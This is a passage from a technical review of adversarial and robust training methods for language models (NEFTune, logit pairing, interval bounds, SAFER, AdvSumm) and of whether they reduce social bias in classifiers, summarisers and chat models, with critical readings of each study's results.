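X holds the embeddings of L tokens with d numbers each, and every entry of u is a random number between −1 and 1. The scaling, borrowed from FreeLB and related work, keeps the Euclidean norm of the noise at about α/√3 regardless of the text's length. With α = 5, a 50-token text and 4,096 numbers per token, each number moves by up to 0.011, about a thousand times the scale of R3F's noise. Even so, when Jain and colleagues converted noisy embeddings back to the nearest tokens, no tokens changed for α up to 15, the highest value they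 used in training.

The models were scored with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. LLaMA-2-7B won 29.8% of comparisons after instruction tuning on the Alpaca dataset without noise, and 64.7% after tuning with noise. Its average win rate over four datasets rose from 57.7% to 72.8%, and the 70-billion-parameter model improved from 75.0% to 88.8% on the one dataset tried. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

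Longer answers, which judges tend to prefer, explain some of the gain but probably not all of it. On Alpaca, noise lengthened the average answer from 375 to 1,062 characters. Jain and colleagues tried to reproduce the gain through length alone, using the older LLaMA-1. Asking the model for long and comprehensive answers raised its win rate from 32.4% to 48.0%, about half of NEFTune's gain, although these answers averaged only 621 characters. Preventing the model from stopping early produced answers as long as NEFTune's but a win rate of only 38.6%.

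The gain also seems smaller than GPT-4's ratings suggest. When Jain and colleagues compared 140 pairs of answers themselves, without being told which was which, they preferred NEFTune in 88 cases and the ordinary model in 30, with 22 draws. NEFTune's win rate was therefore 74.6%, excluding draws, compared with 92.8% when GPT-4 judged the same pairs. They also trained most models at three noise levels and reported the one that scored best on AlpacaEval, which slightly favours NEFTune.

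They suggest that noise reduces overfitting. The NEFTune model fitted its training responses less closely and had a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset. On LLaMA-1, NEFTune raised the win rate from 62.3% to 67.5%, while FreeLB, even after tuning, raised it only to 63.5%. A computed direction gave no advantage over random noise in chat quality, at least on the one model and dataset tested.

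The gains are smaller with QLoRA, a parameter-efficient method that also compresses the model. The best noise level improved LLaMA-2-7B trained with QLoRA on Alpaca from 26.7% to 31.4%, as judged by ChatGPT. With full fine-tuning and the same judge, the score rose from 48.3% to 62.6%. For a 30-billion-parameter model trained with QLoRA, the gain was at most 2.1 points.

Other researchers have tried NEFTune in medicine. *Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024) tested it as a replacement for standard instruction tuning of clinical models and found that a noise level of α = 5 worked best. Its printed formula puts α inside the square root. If the experiments used that formula, the noise was less than half as strong as α = 5 gives in the original method.

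Jain and colleagues did not rigorously test how NEFTune affects toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. They warn that tuning a chat model further with noise may weaken its ability to avoid toxic output.

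## Word-substitution robustness and fairness in text classifiers

The chat-model studies trained for robustness but did not measure social bias. Researchers have tested the connection between the two more directly on text classifiers. Their reasoning is that a robust classifier keeps its answer when someone replaces a word with another that should make no difference. In most tasks, swapping "he" for "she" should make no difference, so a classifier that is robust to this swap treats men and women alike in that sense.

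### Counterfactual token fairness

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, connected the two fields. Their example was a toxicity classifier, a model that flags abusive comments. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic, and "Some people are straight" a probability of 2%. Counterfactual token fairness limits how far such a swap may move the prediction:

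|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ c, for every comment x and every x′ in Φ(x)

Here f(x) is the predicted probability that x is toxic, Φ(x) is the set of versions of x with one identity term swapped for another, and c is the largest difference allowed. This is an ordinary robustness requirement in which the only permitted changes are identity-term swaps.

Garg and colleagues tried three ways to meet it. Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. Counterfactual augmentation adds swapped comments to the training data, with their original labels. Counterfactual logit pairing adds a penalty to the ordinary loss J:

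J(f(x), y) + λ · |g(x) − g(x′)|

The logit g(x) is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. Probabilities of 98% and 2% have logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so the penalty for the pair above would be 7.8λ. SMART also penalises changes in the prediction, but it searches for a harmful perturbation, whereas logit pairing draws the swap x′ at random. Logit pairing is therefore closely related to adversarial training but not strictly a form of it.

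Garg and colleagues trained their classifiers on Wikipedia comments and measured fairness on comments from another forum. In the table, the swap gap is how much the prediction for a harmless comment changes, on average, when its identity terms are swapped. The last two columns show the average difference in error rates between comments that mention different groups.

| Training | Swap gap, trained terms | Swap gap, new terms | False positive gap | True positive gap |
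|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Strong logit pairing almost eliminated the swap gap for the 35 terms used in training, with no loss of overall performance, but helped much less with terms the model had not seen swapped. It also halved the false positive gap but widened the true positive gap by more than a third. The weakest penalty left half of the swap gap but had the lowest total of the two error gaps. The study that proposed the link therefore already contained evidence that more invariance does not always make error rates more equal.

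Part of the reason is that some swaps should change the label. "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. A model that has learnt to ignore identity terms will tend to miss abuse that depends on them. Garg and colleagues call pairs whose labels should differ asymmetric counterfactuals. They examined 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model caught and the model with λ = 5 missed, and judged that 27 had one.

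### Interval bound propagation

Logit pairing encourages invariance but does not guarantee it. Certified robustness guarantees that no change within a defined set alters the prediction, or alters it only with a stated small probability. Ordinary texts have too many possible changes to check one by one. Under the substitutions allowed in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), the median IMDB film review has 10³¹ possible versions.

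Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation instead, which works as follows:

1. For each word, the program collects the embeddings of the word and its permitted substitutes, and notes the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains all the embeddings.
2. Layer by layer, it computes the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take, given the ranges in the layer before.
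3. At the output, it obtains an upper bound u on the loss. If the correct label still wins in the worst case, no combination of substitutions can change the prediction.

The opening section's linear classifier, with weights (2, −1), shows why the bound can be too pessimistic. Suppose "he" has the embedding (0.5, −0.2) and "she" has (0.3, −0.4). Their scores are 1.2 and 1.0. The box runs from 0.3 to 0.5 in the first coordinate and from −0.4 to −0.2 in the second, so the computed range is 0.8 to 1.4, with both extremes at corners where there is no word.

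Training then minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss L and the bound:

min over θ of Σ [ (1 − κ) · L + κ · u ]

The weight κ starts at zero and rises during training. The training objective is a version of the min-max objective behind adversarial training. Projected gradient descent can underestimate the inner maximum because it can miss the worst case, while interval bounds can only overestimate it. On IMDB, Jia and colleagues' models were 75% accurate under attack, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after data augmentation.

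The overestimate grows with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds become too loose to use with a model as deep as BERT.

### SAFER

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this problem by treating the model as a black box. Its method, one of the defences in Li and colleagues' benchmark, is a form of randomised smoothing, in which the output is in effect a vote among the model's predictions for randomly altered copies of a text.

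Let g(X, y) be the share of copies of text X that receive label y. If an attacker replaces words in X with synonyms, the copies are drawn from slightly different lists of replacements, but the lists overlap. Ye and colleagues proved that g can therefore change by at most

q = 1 − (product of the overlaps for the words attacked)

A word's overlap is the smallest share of its replacement list that also appears in the list of any one of its synonyms. The prediction is certain not to change if the correct label leads the runner-up by more than 2q.

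Suppose the correct label wins on 85% of copies and the only other label on 15%, a lead of 0.70. If the attacker can change two words, each with an overlap of 95%, q is 1 − 0.95², or about 0.10. The lead is well above 2q, which is about 0.20, so the guarantee holds. With ten such words, q is about 0.40 and 2q is about 0.80, which is more than the lead, so there is no guarantee. The program estimates g from a sample of copies, so even a positive result has a small stated chance of being wrong.

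On IMDB, BERT with SAFER gave correct, certifiably robust predictions for 87.35% of reviews. Longer replacement lists make the model smoother but can obscure the text's meaning. When the limit rose from 100 to 1,000 replacements per word, a convolutional network's ordinary accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. Ye and colleagues also train on randomly altered text, a form of data augmentation.

### A direct test on two datasets

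In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested whether applying interval bounds to a small convolutional network and SAFER to BERT reduces gaps between groups.

The first dataset, Jigsaw, is for toxicity classification. It contains 1.8 million comments from online forums, and people labelled about 450,000 of them for the identities they mention, according to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). The second, Bias in Bios, is for predicting a person's occupation from an online biography. The original version, introduced in *Bias in Bios* (2019), has 397,340 biographies and 28 occupations. Pruksachatkun and colleagues used about 270,000 biographies.

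They measured each gap by adding up how far every group's rate departs from the overall rate:

gap = Σ over groups z of | rate for z − overall rate |

For example, if a classifier recognises the occupations of 80% of men and 70% of women, and 75% overall, the true positive gap is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. On Jigsaw, the equalised odds gap adds the true positive and false positive gaps over several genders and sexual orientations. On Bias in Bios, Pruksachatkun and colleagues report only the true positive gap between men and women, so the sizes of the gaps on the two datasets are not comparable.

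The performance measure for Jigsaw is AUC, the probability that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. For Bias in Bios it is accuracy, according to the paper's text, though the tables label it AUC.

| Model and training | Jigsaw, AUC | Jigsaw, equalised odds gap | Bios, performance | Bios, true positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.957 | 0.508 | 0.787 | 0.131 |
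| Interval bounds | 0.913 | 0.184 | 0.743 | 0.127 |
| Interval bounds with gender swaps | 0.947 | 0.237 | 0.749 | 0.104 |
| Instance weighting | 0.955 | 0.505 | 0.755 | 0.118 |
| Debiased embeddings | 0.951 | 0.525 | 0.767 | 0.106 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.955 | 0.491 | 0.773 | 0.114 |
| Interval bounds and instance weighting | 0.889 | 0.165 | 0.732 | 0.113 |
| Interval bounds and debiased embeddings | 0.923 | 0.459 | 0.735 | 0.101 |
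| Interval bounds and adversarial debiasing | 0.920 | 0.473 | 0.725 | 0.112 |
| BERT | 0.914 | 0.553 | 0.796 | 0.148 |
| SAFER | 0.918 | 0.286 | 0.744 | 0.134 |
| SAFER with gender swaps | 0.968 | 0.347 | 0.761 | 0.097 |

On Jigsaw, the gap fell by nearly two thirds with interval bounds and by about half with SAFER, but on Bias in Bios it barely changed with either method. Pruksachatkun and colleagues write that interval bounds reduced bias more than the debiasing methods on both datasets, but on Bias in Bios all three debiasing methods left a smaller gap than interval bounds alone.

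Performance fell with the plain robust methods in three of the four comparisons. The exception was SAFER on Jigsaw, where the BERT baseline looks weak. BERT normally outperforms a small convolutional network, but here its AUC was lower (0.914 against 0.957). BERT reached 0.968 with SAFER and gender swaps, so it was evidently capable of more, and better training may also explain part of the fairness gain.

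The standard substitution lists contain synonyms and related words but no explicit gender swaps, so "girl" can become "girls" or "women" but not "boy". Pruksachatkun and colleagues therefore added pairs such as "he" and "she". On Bias in Bios, this produced most of the improvement. On Jigsaw, it made the gap wider than with the standard lists, though still much narrower than with ordinary training. They suggest this is because the added pairs cover only men and women, while the Jigsaw measure includes other genders and sexual orientations. That could explain why the pairs did not help, but not why they widened the gap. AUC rose in both Jigsaw cases, so perhaps these models kept more of their performance and therefore reduced the gap less.

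The results only partly support the paper's other conclusion, that robustness and debiasing work better together than apart. Adding instance weighting, which gives some training examples more influence than others, to interval bounds lowered the Jigsaw gap slightly, to 0.165, but that model also had the lowest AUC in the table. The other two combinations had gaps of 0.459 and 0.473, more than twice that of interval bounds alone. On Bias in Bios, all three combinations did better than either of their parts alone, but debiased embeddings with interval bounds (0.101) did barely better than interval bounds with gender swaps (0.104). Pruksachatkun and colleagues give one figure per setting and no measure of variation between training runs, so differences this small may be noise.

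### Was robustness the cause?

Larger gains in robustness did not go with larger reductions in the gaps, although they generally should have if robustness reduced the gaps. With SAFER on Jigsaw, certified accuracy rose only from 0.950 to 0.967, while the gap halved. On Bias in Bios, certified accuracy rose from 0.164 to 0.726 with SAFER and from 0.115 to 0.702 with interval bounds, but the gaps shrank by only 9% and 3% respectively.

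On Jigsaw, the model trained with interval bounds may instead look fairer because it flags few comments. A classifier can have equal rates across groups by performing equally badly on all of them, as Pruksachatkun and colleagues acknowledge. The great majority of Jigsaw comments are harmless, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be right most of the time, perfectly robust to word swaps, and perfectly fair by this measure. With interval bounds, the false positive gap fell from 0.197 to 0.005, as would be expected if the model rarely flagged harmless comments about any group. The remaining true positive gap of 0.179 shows that it did flag some toxic comments. The AUC of 0.913 doesn't show how many comments the model flagged, because AUC measures only how well it ranks them. The overall true positive and false positive rates would show this, but the paper doesn't give them.

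Pruksachatkun and colleagues also looked for a mechanism with LIME, which estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. On Jigsaw, the number of gender words among the five most important per comment fell from 37 to 23 with interval bounds and from 69 to 37 with SAFER. However, they ran LIME only on comments that the ordinary model had wrongly flagged and the robust one had classified correctly, which made a drop more likely to appear. On Bias in Bios, the number of gender words among the top 50 fell from 626 to 500 with interval bounds and to 429 with SAFER. The models apparently relied less on gender words there too, yet the true positive gap stayed almost the same.

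### Why ignoring "he" and "she" doesn't equalise errors

Suppose a classifier labels a biography as a surgeon's only if it contains the word "operations". The word appears in the biographies of 80 out of 100 male surgeons but only 50 out of 100 female surgeons, because more of the women write about research. The classifier's true positive rate is therefore 80% for men and 50% for women, even though swapping "he" and "she" cannot change its output.

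| Rule | Men found | Women found | True positive gap | Passes the swap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "operations" | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.30 | yes |
| "operations", or "she" and "research" | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.00 | no |

The second rule finds 30 of the women whom the first missed. It closes the gap by using gender, so it would no longer classify those 30 as surgeons if their biographies said "he". It would also mislabel some female scientists, an error that the true positive rate for surgeons does not measure. Garg and colleagues make the general point that a classifier can satisfy either criterion while completely failing the other.

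*Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (2024) treats equalised odds as invariance among examples with the same true label. This invariance concerns everything in a text that varies with the group, such as whether surgeons write about operations or research in their biographies, whereas a word swap changes only a few terms.

Toxicity classifiers probably benefit more because their errors often come from the identity terms themselves. In Garg and colleagues' example, the word "gay" alone raised a harmless sentence's toxicity score to 98%. Making the model less sensitive to single words directly addresses this problem. In Bias in Bios, by contrast, gender is tied to the content of the biography. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports that occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy.

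### Later tests on classifiers

Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, applied counterfactual augmentation to BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT. They swapped group terms in 2,649 posts using four methods. Two used a language model, one with a fixed list of 85 terms and one without. The third kept only swaps that a language model rated at least as likely as the original, and the fourth used a dictionary sorted by category and part of speech. The fairness tests used short templates, such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by a group term.

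| Training data | Swap gap, toxic templates | Swap gap, harmless templates | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Language model, free choice | 0.26 | 0.011 | 0.18 |
| Language model, fixed list | 0.32 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Likely swaps | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| Dictionary | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.36 |

Every method narrowed the equalised odds gap but also made predictions on toxic templates less consistent. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps introduced new biases. That explanation doesn't fit well with the third method, which often produced ungrammatical Dutch and still had the best results of the four on all three measures. Perhaps the retrained models had become less likely to flag anything, since the share of offensive posts they caught fell from 91% to about 80%. A more cautious model would let nearly all harmless templates pass, whatever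 the group, while more of the toxic ones would fall close to the threshold, where a single term can change the decision.

Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, sought to certify that swapping gendered words would not change a classifier's prediction. They trained an embedding layer to place gendered words very close together, froze it, and trained small transformers to predict from census descriptions whether someone earned more than $50,000. They then computed how far each sentence's embeddings could move without changing the prediction, and checked whether the nearby gendered words fell within that distance.

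A model with eight transformer blocks was certified on 90% of 50 sentences and one with ten blocks on 12%, although both were 88% accurate. The deeper model may depend more on gender or may only be harder to verify, and the method can't distinguish the two. Certification also doesn't measure error rates. Occupation and working hours differ between men and women in census data, so a fully certified model could still make errors more often for one sex.

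In the most recent study of classifiers, *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) fine-tuned LegalBERT to predict which human-rights articles a court case involves. Their main method added a penalty based on stereotypes of warmth and competence, and a comparison model used conventional pairs of gendered words. Over five training runs each, neither reduced the disparities between groups. As with Bias in Bios, treating gendered words alike did not remove differences that may lie elsewhere in the text.

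### From classifiers to free text

A chat model's reply may have no single label to compare, and replies vary even when the prompt stays the same. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) therefore compares sets of replies for two groups.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tested swaps during reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores a language model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (black or white) or gender. To handle asymmetric counterfactuals, they labelled whether the difference should matter in each pair, and trained on the 1,737 pairs where it should not.

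The reward model was biased. When it scored the same reply for both prompts in a pair, it scored the white version higher in 69.0% of comparisons and the male version higher in 73.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning made replies more helpful but widened the differences between groups.

Demir and colleagues tried four training objectives that link the two prompts in a pair. One extends logit pairing to text generation by penalising differences in the predicted next token. It did well on multiple-choice fairness tests but much worse when judge models rated free replies, where the replies to the two prompts started out alike and then diverged. The best objective for free replies swapped the demographic words in one set of replies so that the reward model could score both sets under the same prompt. All four slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. The starting model was less biased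 than any of the models trained with these objectives, but it was also unhelpful.

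## AdvSumm: does embedding perturbation reduce bias in summaries?

The classifier studies in the previous section changed words or penalised the effect of changing them. Other methods perturb embedding vectors instead, but research on the best-known ones does not show whether this also reduces social bias. Liu and colleagues did not test ALUM for bias, and Zhao and Mao left GenerAT's effect on bias to future work. Nobody appears to have published a test of ALUM, FreeLB or SMART models on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs or a similar benchmark.

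ALUM would be the easiest of the three to test. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs compare the probabilities a model gives to words, and a model pre-trained with ALUM still predicts masked words. FreeLB and SMART produce classifiers, which have usually lost the layer that does this. Instead, researchers would have to compare the classifiers' error rates between groups on a labelled task such as Bias in Bios.

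*RobustDebias* comes close to such a test, but it does not perturb the inputs. It continues BERT's masked-word training with a min-max objective whose inner maximum is over groups of sentences, such as those with gendered or religious terms. Training therefore focuses on whichever group the model currently predicts worst. The paper reports less bias across several demographics with little loss of performance.

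The most direct evidence on embedding perturbation comes from text summarisation. In *AdvSumm*, Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) trained summarisers with gradient-based perturbations and measured two kinds of bias. Their method does not use a list of groups or biased words.

### One gradient step between encoder and decoder

AdvSumm works on encoder-decoder models, which have two halves. The encoder reads the article and produces a vector for each token, and the decoder writes the summary from those vectors. Gupta and colleagues used two such models, BART and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. During fine-tuning, the program does the following with each article x and its reference summary y:

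1. The encoder turns x into vectors e.
2. The decoder predicts y from e, and the program computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to e.
3. The program takes one step of the fast gradient sign method, e′ = e + ε · sign(∂L/∂e).
4. The decoder predicts the same summary y from e′, and the program updates both halves of the model to lower that loss.

Each vector in e, which Gupta and colleagues call an embedding, already contains information from the surrounding text. AdvSumm is therefore closer to the hidden-layer training of chat models than to FreeLB and SMART, which perturb the token embeddings that enter the model. Unlike SMART and CreAT, it also has no loss on unperturbed vectors.

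The method adds fairly little computation because the search for a perturbation runs only the decoder. If the encoder and decoder take equal computation, training takes about one and a half times as much as ordinary fine-tuning. Back-translation, the comparison method in the experiments, translates text into German and back, and doubles the number of training examples.

The paper's pseudocode adds the gradient itself, capped at ε, whereas the formula in step 3 adds ε times the gradient's sign. Gradient coordinates are usually tiny, so a cap of 0.01 or 0.1 would rarely change them. But these two values gave very different results in the experiments, which suggests that Gupta and colleagues used the formula.

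### Bias as a failure of generalisation

This procedure doesn't refer to nationality, politics or any other attribute, but there is a rough argument for expecting it to reduce bias. A summariser learns from its training data that certain names tend to go with certain nationalities. This shortcut works on most articles but fails on one about a German called Minh Nguyen. A model that generalised well would rely on what the article says about him. Adversarial training can improve generalisation, so it should weaken such shortcuts, whatever they are.

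Gupta and colleagues support the last step with the theorem of Yi and colleagues, which links robustness to accuracy on shifted data. As the section on ALUM explained, the theorem's bound is far too loose to guarantee anything for realistic inputs. It also covers only shifts of limited size, and replacing a name may move the encoder's output much further than ε.

A small example shows why perturbation could either reduce or increase bias. Suppose a decoder's choice of whether to write "German" depends on two signals, one from the article's text and one from the name, which always agree in training. The text signal has a value of 1 and the name signal a value of 0.3. If both weights start small, positive and equal, one step of ordinary training increases them in the ratio 1 to 0.3, so the text counts about three times as much as the name. With ε = 0.2, the perturbation lowers the signals to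 0.8 and 0.1, so adversarial training makes the model rely less on the name, with the text now counting eight times as much.

If we swap the values so that the name is the stronger signal, the same arithmetic makes the name count eight times as much as the text. Adversarial training gives more weight to whichever signal is harder to overturn, and a strong stereotype can be harder to overturn than a passing mention in the article. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether adversarial training reduces bias in a given model.

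### Nationalities inferred from names

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues designed the first test in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (2023). They took articles about people and replaced each person's name with one associated with another country, leaving the other biographical details unchanged. A summariser makes an error if it gives the person a different nationality from the one in the article. For example, given an article about a footballer, BART called him Indian when his name was Ram Gupta and Vietnamese when it was Minh Nguyen.

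Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 204,000 BBC-style news summaries from the XSum dataset and ran them on 71,763 of the altered articles. The table gives the percentage of these articles whose summaries contained a wrong nationality, grouped by the region the new name suggests. The ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with a reference summary, are for summaries of ordinary XSum articles.

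| Model and training | American | Asian | African | European | Overall | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.84 | 13.41 | 0.92 | 7.55 | 5.61 | 43.45 |
| BART, back-translation | 1.08 | 8.69 | 1.32 | 4.75 | 3.96 | 41.91 |
| BART, AdvSumm | 0.40 | 4.42 | 0.27 | 1.96 | 1.76 | 40.02 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.03 | 2.39 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 39.99 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 0.02 | 2.33 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 37.86 |

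With BART, AdvSumm cut the overall error rate by more than two thirds, from roughly 4,000 articles to 1,300, and reduced it in all four regions. Back-translation achieved less than half of that reduction and made errors slightly more common for American and African names. However, when Gupta and colleagues compared individual pairs of countries, they found small increases with AdvSumm for a few, including Great Britain with Japan and Vietnam with the USA.

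Flan-T5 already made few such errors, and AdvSumm did not reliably reduce them. The overall rate fell by 0.04 percentage points, or about 30 articles, which could easily be due to chance. The rate for African names rose from 0.06% to 0.16%, which is still low.

The choice of model mattered more than adversarial training. Plain Flan-T5 had almost the same ROUGE-1 score as BART with AdvSumm, and less than half its error rate. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5's instruction tuning, which included ethical reasoning, helps it avoid biases from pre-training. They did not test this, and the two models also differ in architecture and pre-training data.

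AdvSumm made the errors rarer, but much of the disparity between groups of names remained. Plain BART made 16 times as many errors with Asian names as with American ones, and BART with AdvSumm still made 11 times as many. Ladhak and colleagues had similarly found that other changes to fine-tuning could reduce the number of invented nationalities but did not change the types of bias that appeared.

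The error rate is also an imperfect measure of bias, because a model can lower it by mentioning nationality less often. Suppose one model gives a nationality in 40% of its summaries and gets 14% of those wrong, for an error rate of 5.6%. A second model that is wrong just as often when it gives one, but does so in only 12.6% of its summaries, has an error rate of 1.8%. These rates are close to BART's before and after AdvSumm. The second model would do less harm in practice, but it would associate names with nationalities as strongly as the first. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often each model mentioned a nationality, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from mentioning it less often.

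### Emotive wording in political news

The second test uses data from *NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022). Each item has three American news articles on the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a centrist outlet, and a neutral summary written by an expert. The model's task is to write a neutral summary of the three articles.

Lee and colleagues measure slant with a list of words that people have rated for valence (how positive or negative a word is) and arousal (how intense it is). They discard every word that also appears in the neutral summary, so a report of a riot can use "riot" without penalty. From the remaining words, they keep those with a valence above 0.65 or below 0.35 and add up their arousal ratings. The final score is the average of these sums over all test items, and lower is better.

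To check the score, Lee and colleagues showed people 50 pairs of summaries and asked which summary in each pair was more biased. They recruited only people from outside the United States who considered themselves impartial about US political parties. The majority choice matched the score in 80% of cases, which is respectable for a score based on a word list, though 50 pairs is a small sample.

This is a different kind of bias from the others in this report, because the score doesn't compare how a model treats groups of people. It also doesn't show which side a summary favours, since two summaries that use equally intense language for opposite parties get the same score.

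Gupta and colleagues trained on 2,453 items and tested on 307. The table includes their experiment with different values of ε, which they ran only on Flan-T5.

| Model and training | Positive words | Negative words | Total arousal | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 1.33 | 0.76 | 2.09 | 45.94 |
| BART, back-translation | 1.40 | 0.77 | 2.17 | 46.51 |
| BART, AdvSumm, ε = 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 43.01 |
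| Flan-T5 | 2.19 | 1.07 | 3.26 | 44.81 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm, ε = 0.001 | 1.82 | 0.93 | 2.75 | 44.38 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm, ε = 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 41.07 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm, ε = 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 14.52 |

AdvSumm cut total arousal by 56% with BART and by 74% with Flan-T5. If a typical emotive word has an arousal rating of 0.6, the average BART summary went from about 3.5 such words to about 1.5.

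Back-translation did not reduce bias on this test. Gupta and colleagues applied it to BART, and plain BART had a slightly lower arousal score (2.09) than BART with back-translation (2.17). They nevertheless write that back-translation also did better than plain Flan-T5, and take this as support for the idea that robustness reduces bias. Their remark that Flan-T5 is consistently less biased holds only for the models trained with AdvSumm, because plain Flan-T5's summaries were much more emotive than plain BART's.

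### Lower scores and worse summaries

AdvSumm lowered ROUGE-1 by between 2.1 and 3.7 points in all four comparisons at ε = 0.01, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as reducing bias without compromising the quality of summaries. With BART on XSum, the score fell from 43.45 to 40.02, more than twice the loss from back-translation. The researchers attribute the loss to the well-known trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean data.

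That explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that AdvSumm works by improving generalisation. ROUGE-1 on unseen articles measures generalisation, and AdvSumm lowered it. Back-translation raised it on political news, from 45.94 to 46.51, without making the language less emotive. "Generalisation" here could mean treating unfamiliar names or sources correctly, rather than doing well on typical articles. Even so, these results look less like the gains that FreeLB and SMART made on GLUE than like the results for image classifiers, where adversarial training increased robustness but reduced ordinary accuracy.

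The results for different values of ε raise a more serious doubt. At ε = 0.1, ROUGE-1 collapsed to 14.52, so the summaries had little in common with the references, yet the arousal score improved again, to 0.45, the best in the table. The score is a sum, so a summary that stops early has fewer chances to include an emotive word, and one that only repeats "the" scores zero, the best possible result. For example, a summary scores 1.5 if it contains two emotive words that are not in the reference, "outrage" (arousal 0.8) in the first sentence and "victory" (0.7) in the second. Leaving out the second sentence lowers the score to 0.8 without making the first any more neutral.

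Degraded text probably does not explain the whole improvement. Between ε = 0 and ε = 0.001, arousal fell by 16% and ROUGE-1 by only 0.4 points, which looks like a modest but real benefit. Between ε = 0 and ε = 0.01, arousal fell by 74% and ROUGE-1 by 8%, so the model must have dropped emotive words much faster than it dropped words from the reference. It may have chosen calmer words or written shorter summaries with less added detail. Leaving out slanted detail would be an improvement, since Lee and colleagues count the selection of extra information as a form of framing bias. The average summary length and the arousal per word would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Gupta and colleagues report neither.

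AdvSumm selects ε = 0.01 as the best setting but gives no rule for weighing bias against quality. Its tuning figures at this setting are identical to its final test results, so the setting may have been chosen using the test results. The same value is then used for BART and for the nationality test. ε = 0.001 might have suited someone who cared more about accurate summaries, but the paper reports no BART results at that setting.

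Some of Gupta and colleagues' examples show what the arousal score can miss. In one, about DACA, a programme that protects some young undocumented immigrants from deportation, the generated headline is "Trump to End DACA" and the neutral one is "Reports Say DACA Is Over". The generated headline states as fact what the neutral one attributes to reports, but its positive arousal score is zero. They call this clearly wrong. In another example, AdvSumm's summary of a shooting at a Texas church said the gunman killed two people and wounded three others. The source article mentions no such injuries. Invented details like this caused most of the slant that remained after training, so AdvSumm did not reliably keep the summaries faithful to the articles.

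AdvSumm also can't be applied unchanged to most chat models, because they have only a decoder and so no encoder output to perturb. Gupta and colleagues suggest perturbing the decoder's layers instead. Sheshadri and colleagues had already done this with Llama models, so the technique is feasible.

### When bias forms during training

AdvSumm intervenes at the end of a model's training, but recent evidence suggests that much of the bias appears long before then. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs to measure bias in more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Most of the analysis covers two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia.

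In the smallest OLMo 2 model (one billion parameters), the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pre-training. It then stayed roughly level through the rest of pre-training and through instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The larger models followed the same general pattern.

Yahia and colleagues think that models learn stereotypes the same way they learn language, from which words tend to occur together. To test this, they counted how often the words in each benchmark item appeared together in samples of the training text. Models tended to show a stronger preference for the stereotype on items where these counts also leaned towards it. This correlation was absent at the start of training and significant from step 2,000 onwards, while the models were also quickly getting better at predicting words. An untrained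 model chooses at random, which gives it a perfect stereotype score of 50, so part of the early rise in bias comes from the model learning language at all.

Other training choices changed the overall scores less than the scores for particular kinds of bias. Across ten models trained with different random seeds, the overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by 3.9 percentage points, but the score for bias about physical appearance varied by 19.4. Removing Reddit text from the training data brought gender scores closer to 50 on both benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions.

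Yahia and colleagues also looked inside three small models, before and after they had been trained to follow instructions. They used a procedure called activation patching:

1. They ran the model on a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical sentence, recorded its internal activations, and measured how strongly it preferred the stereotype.
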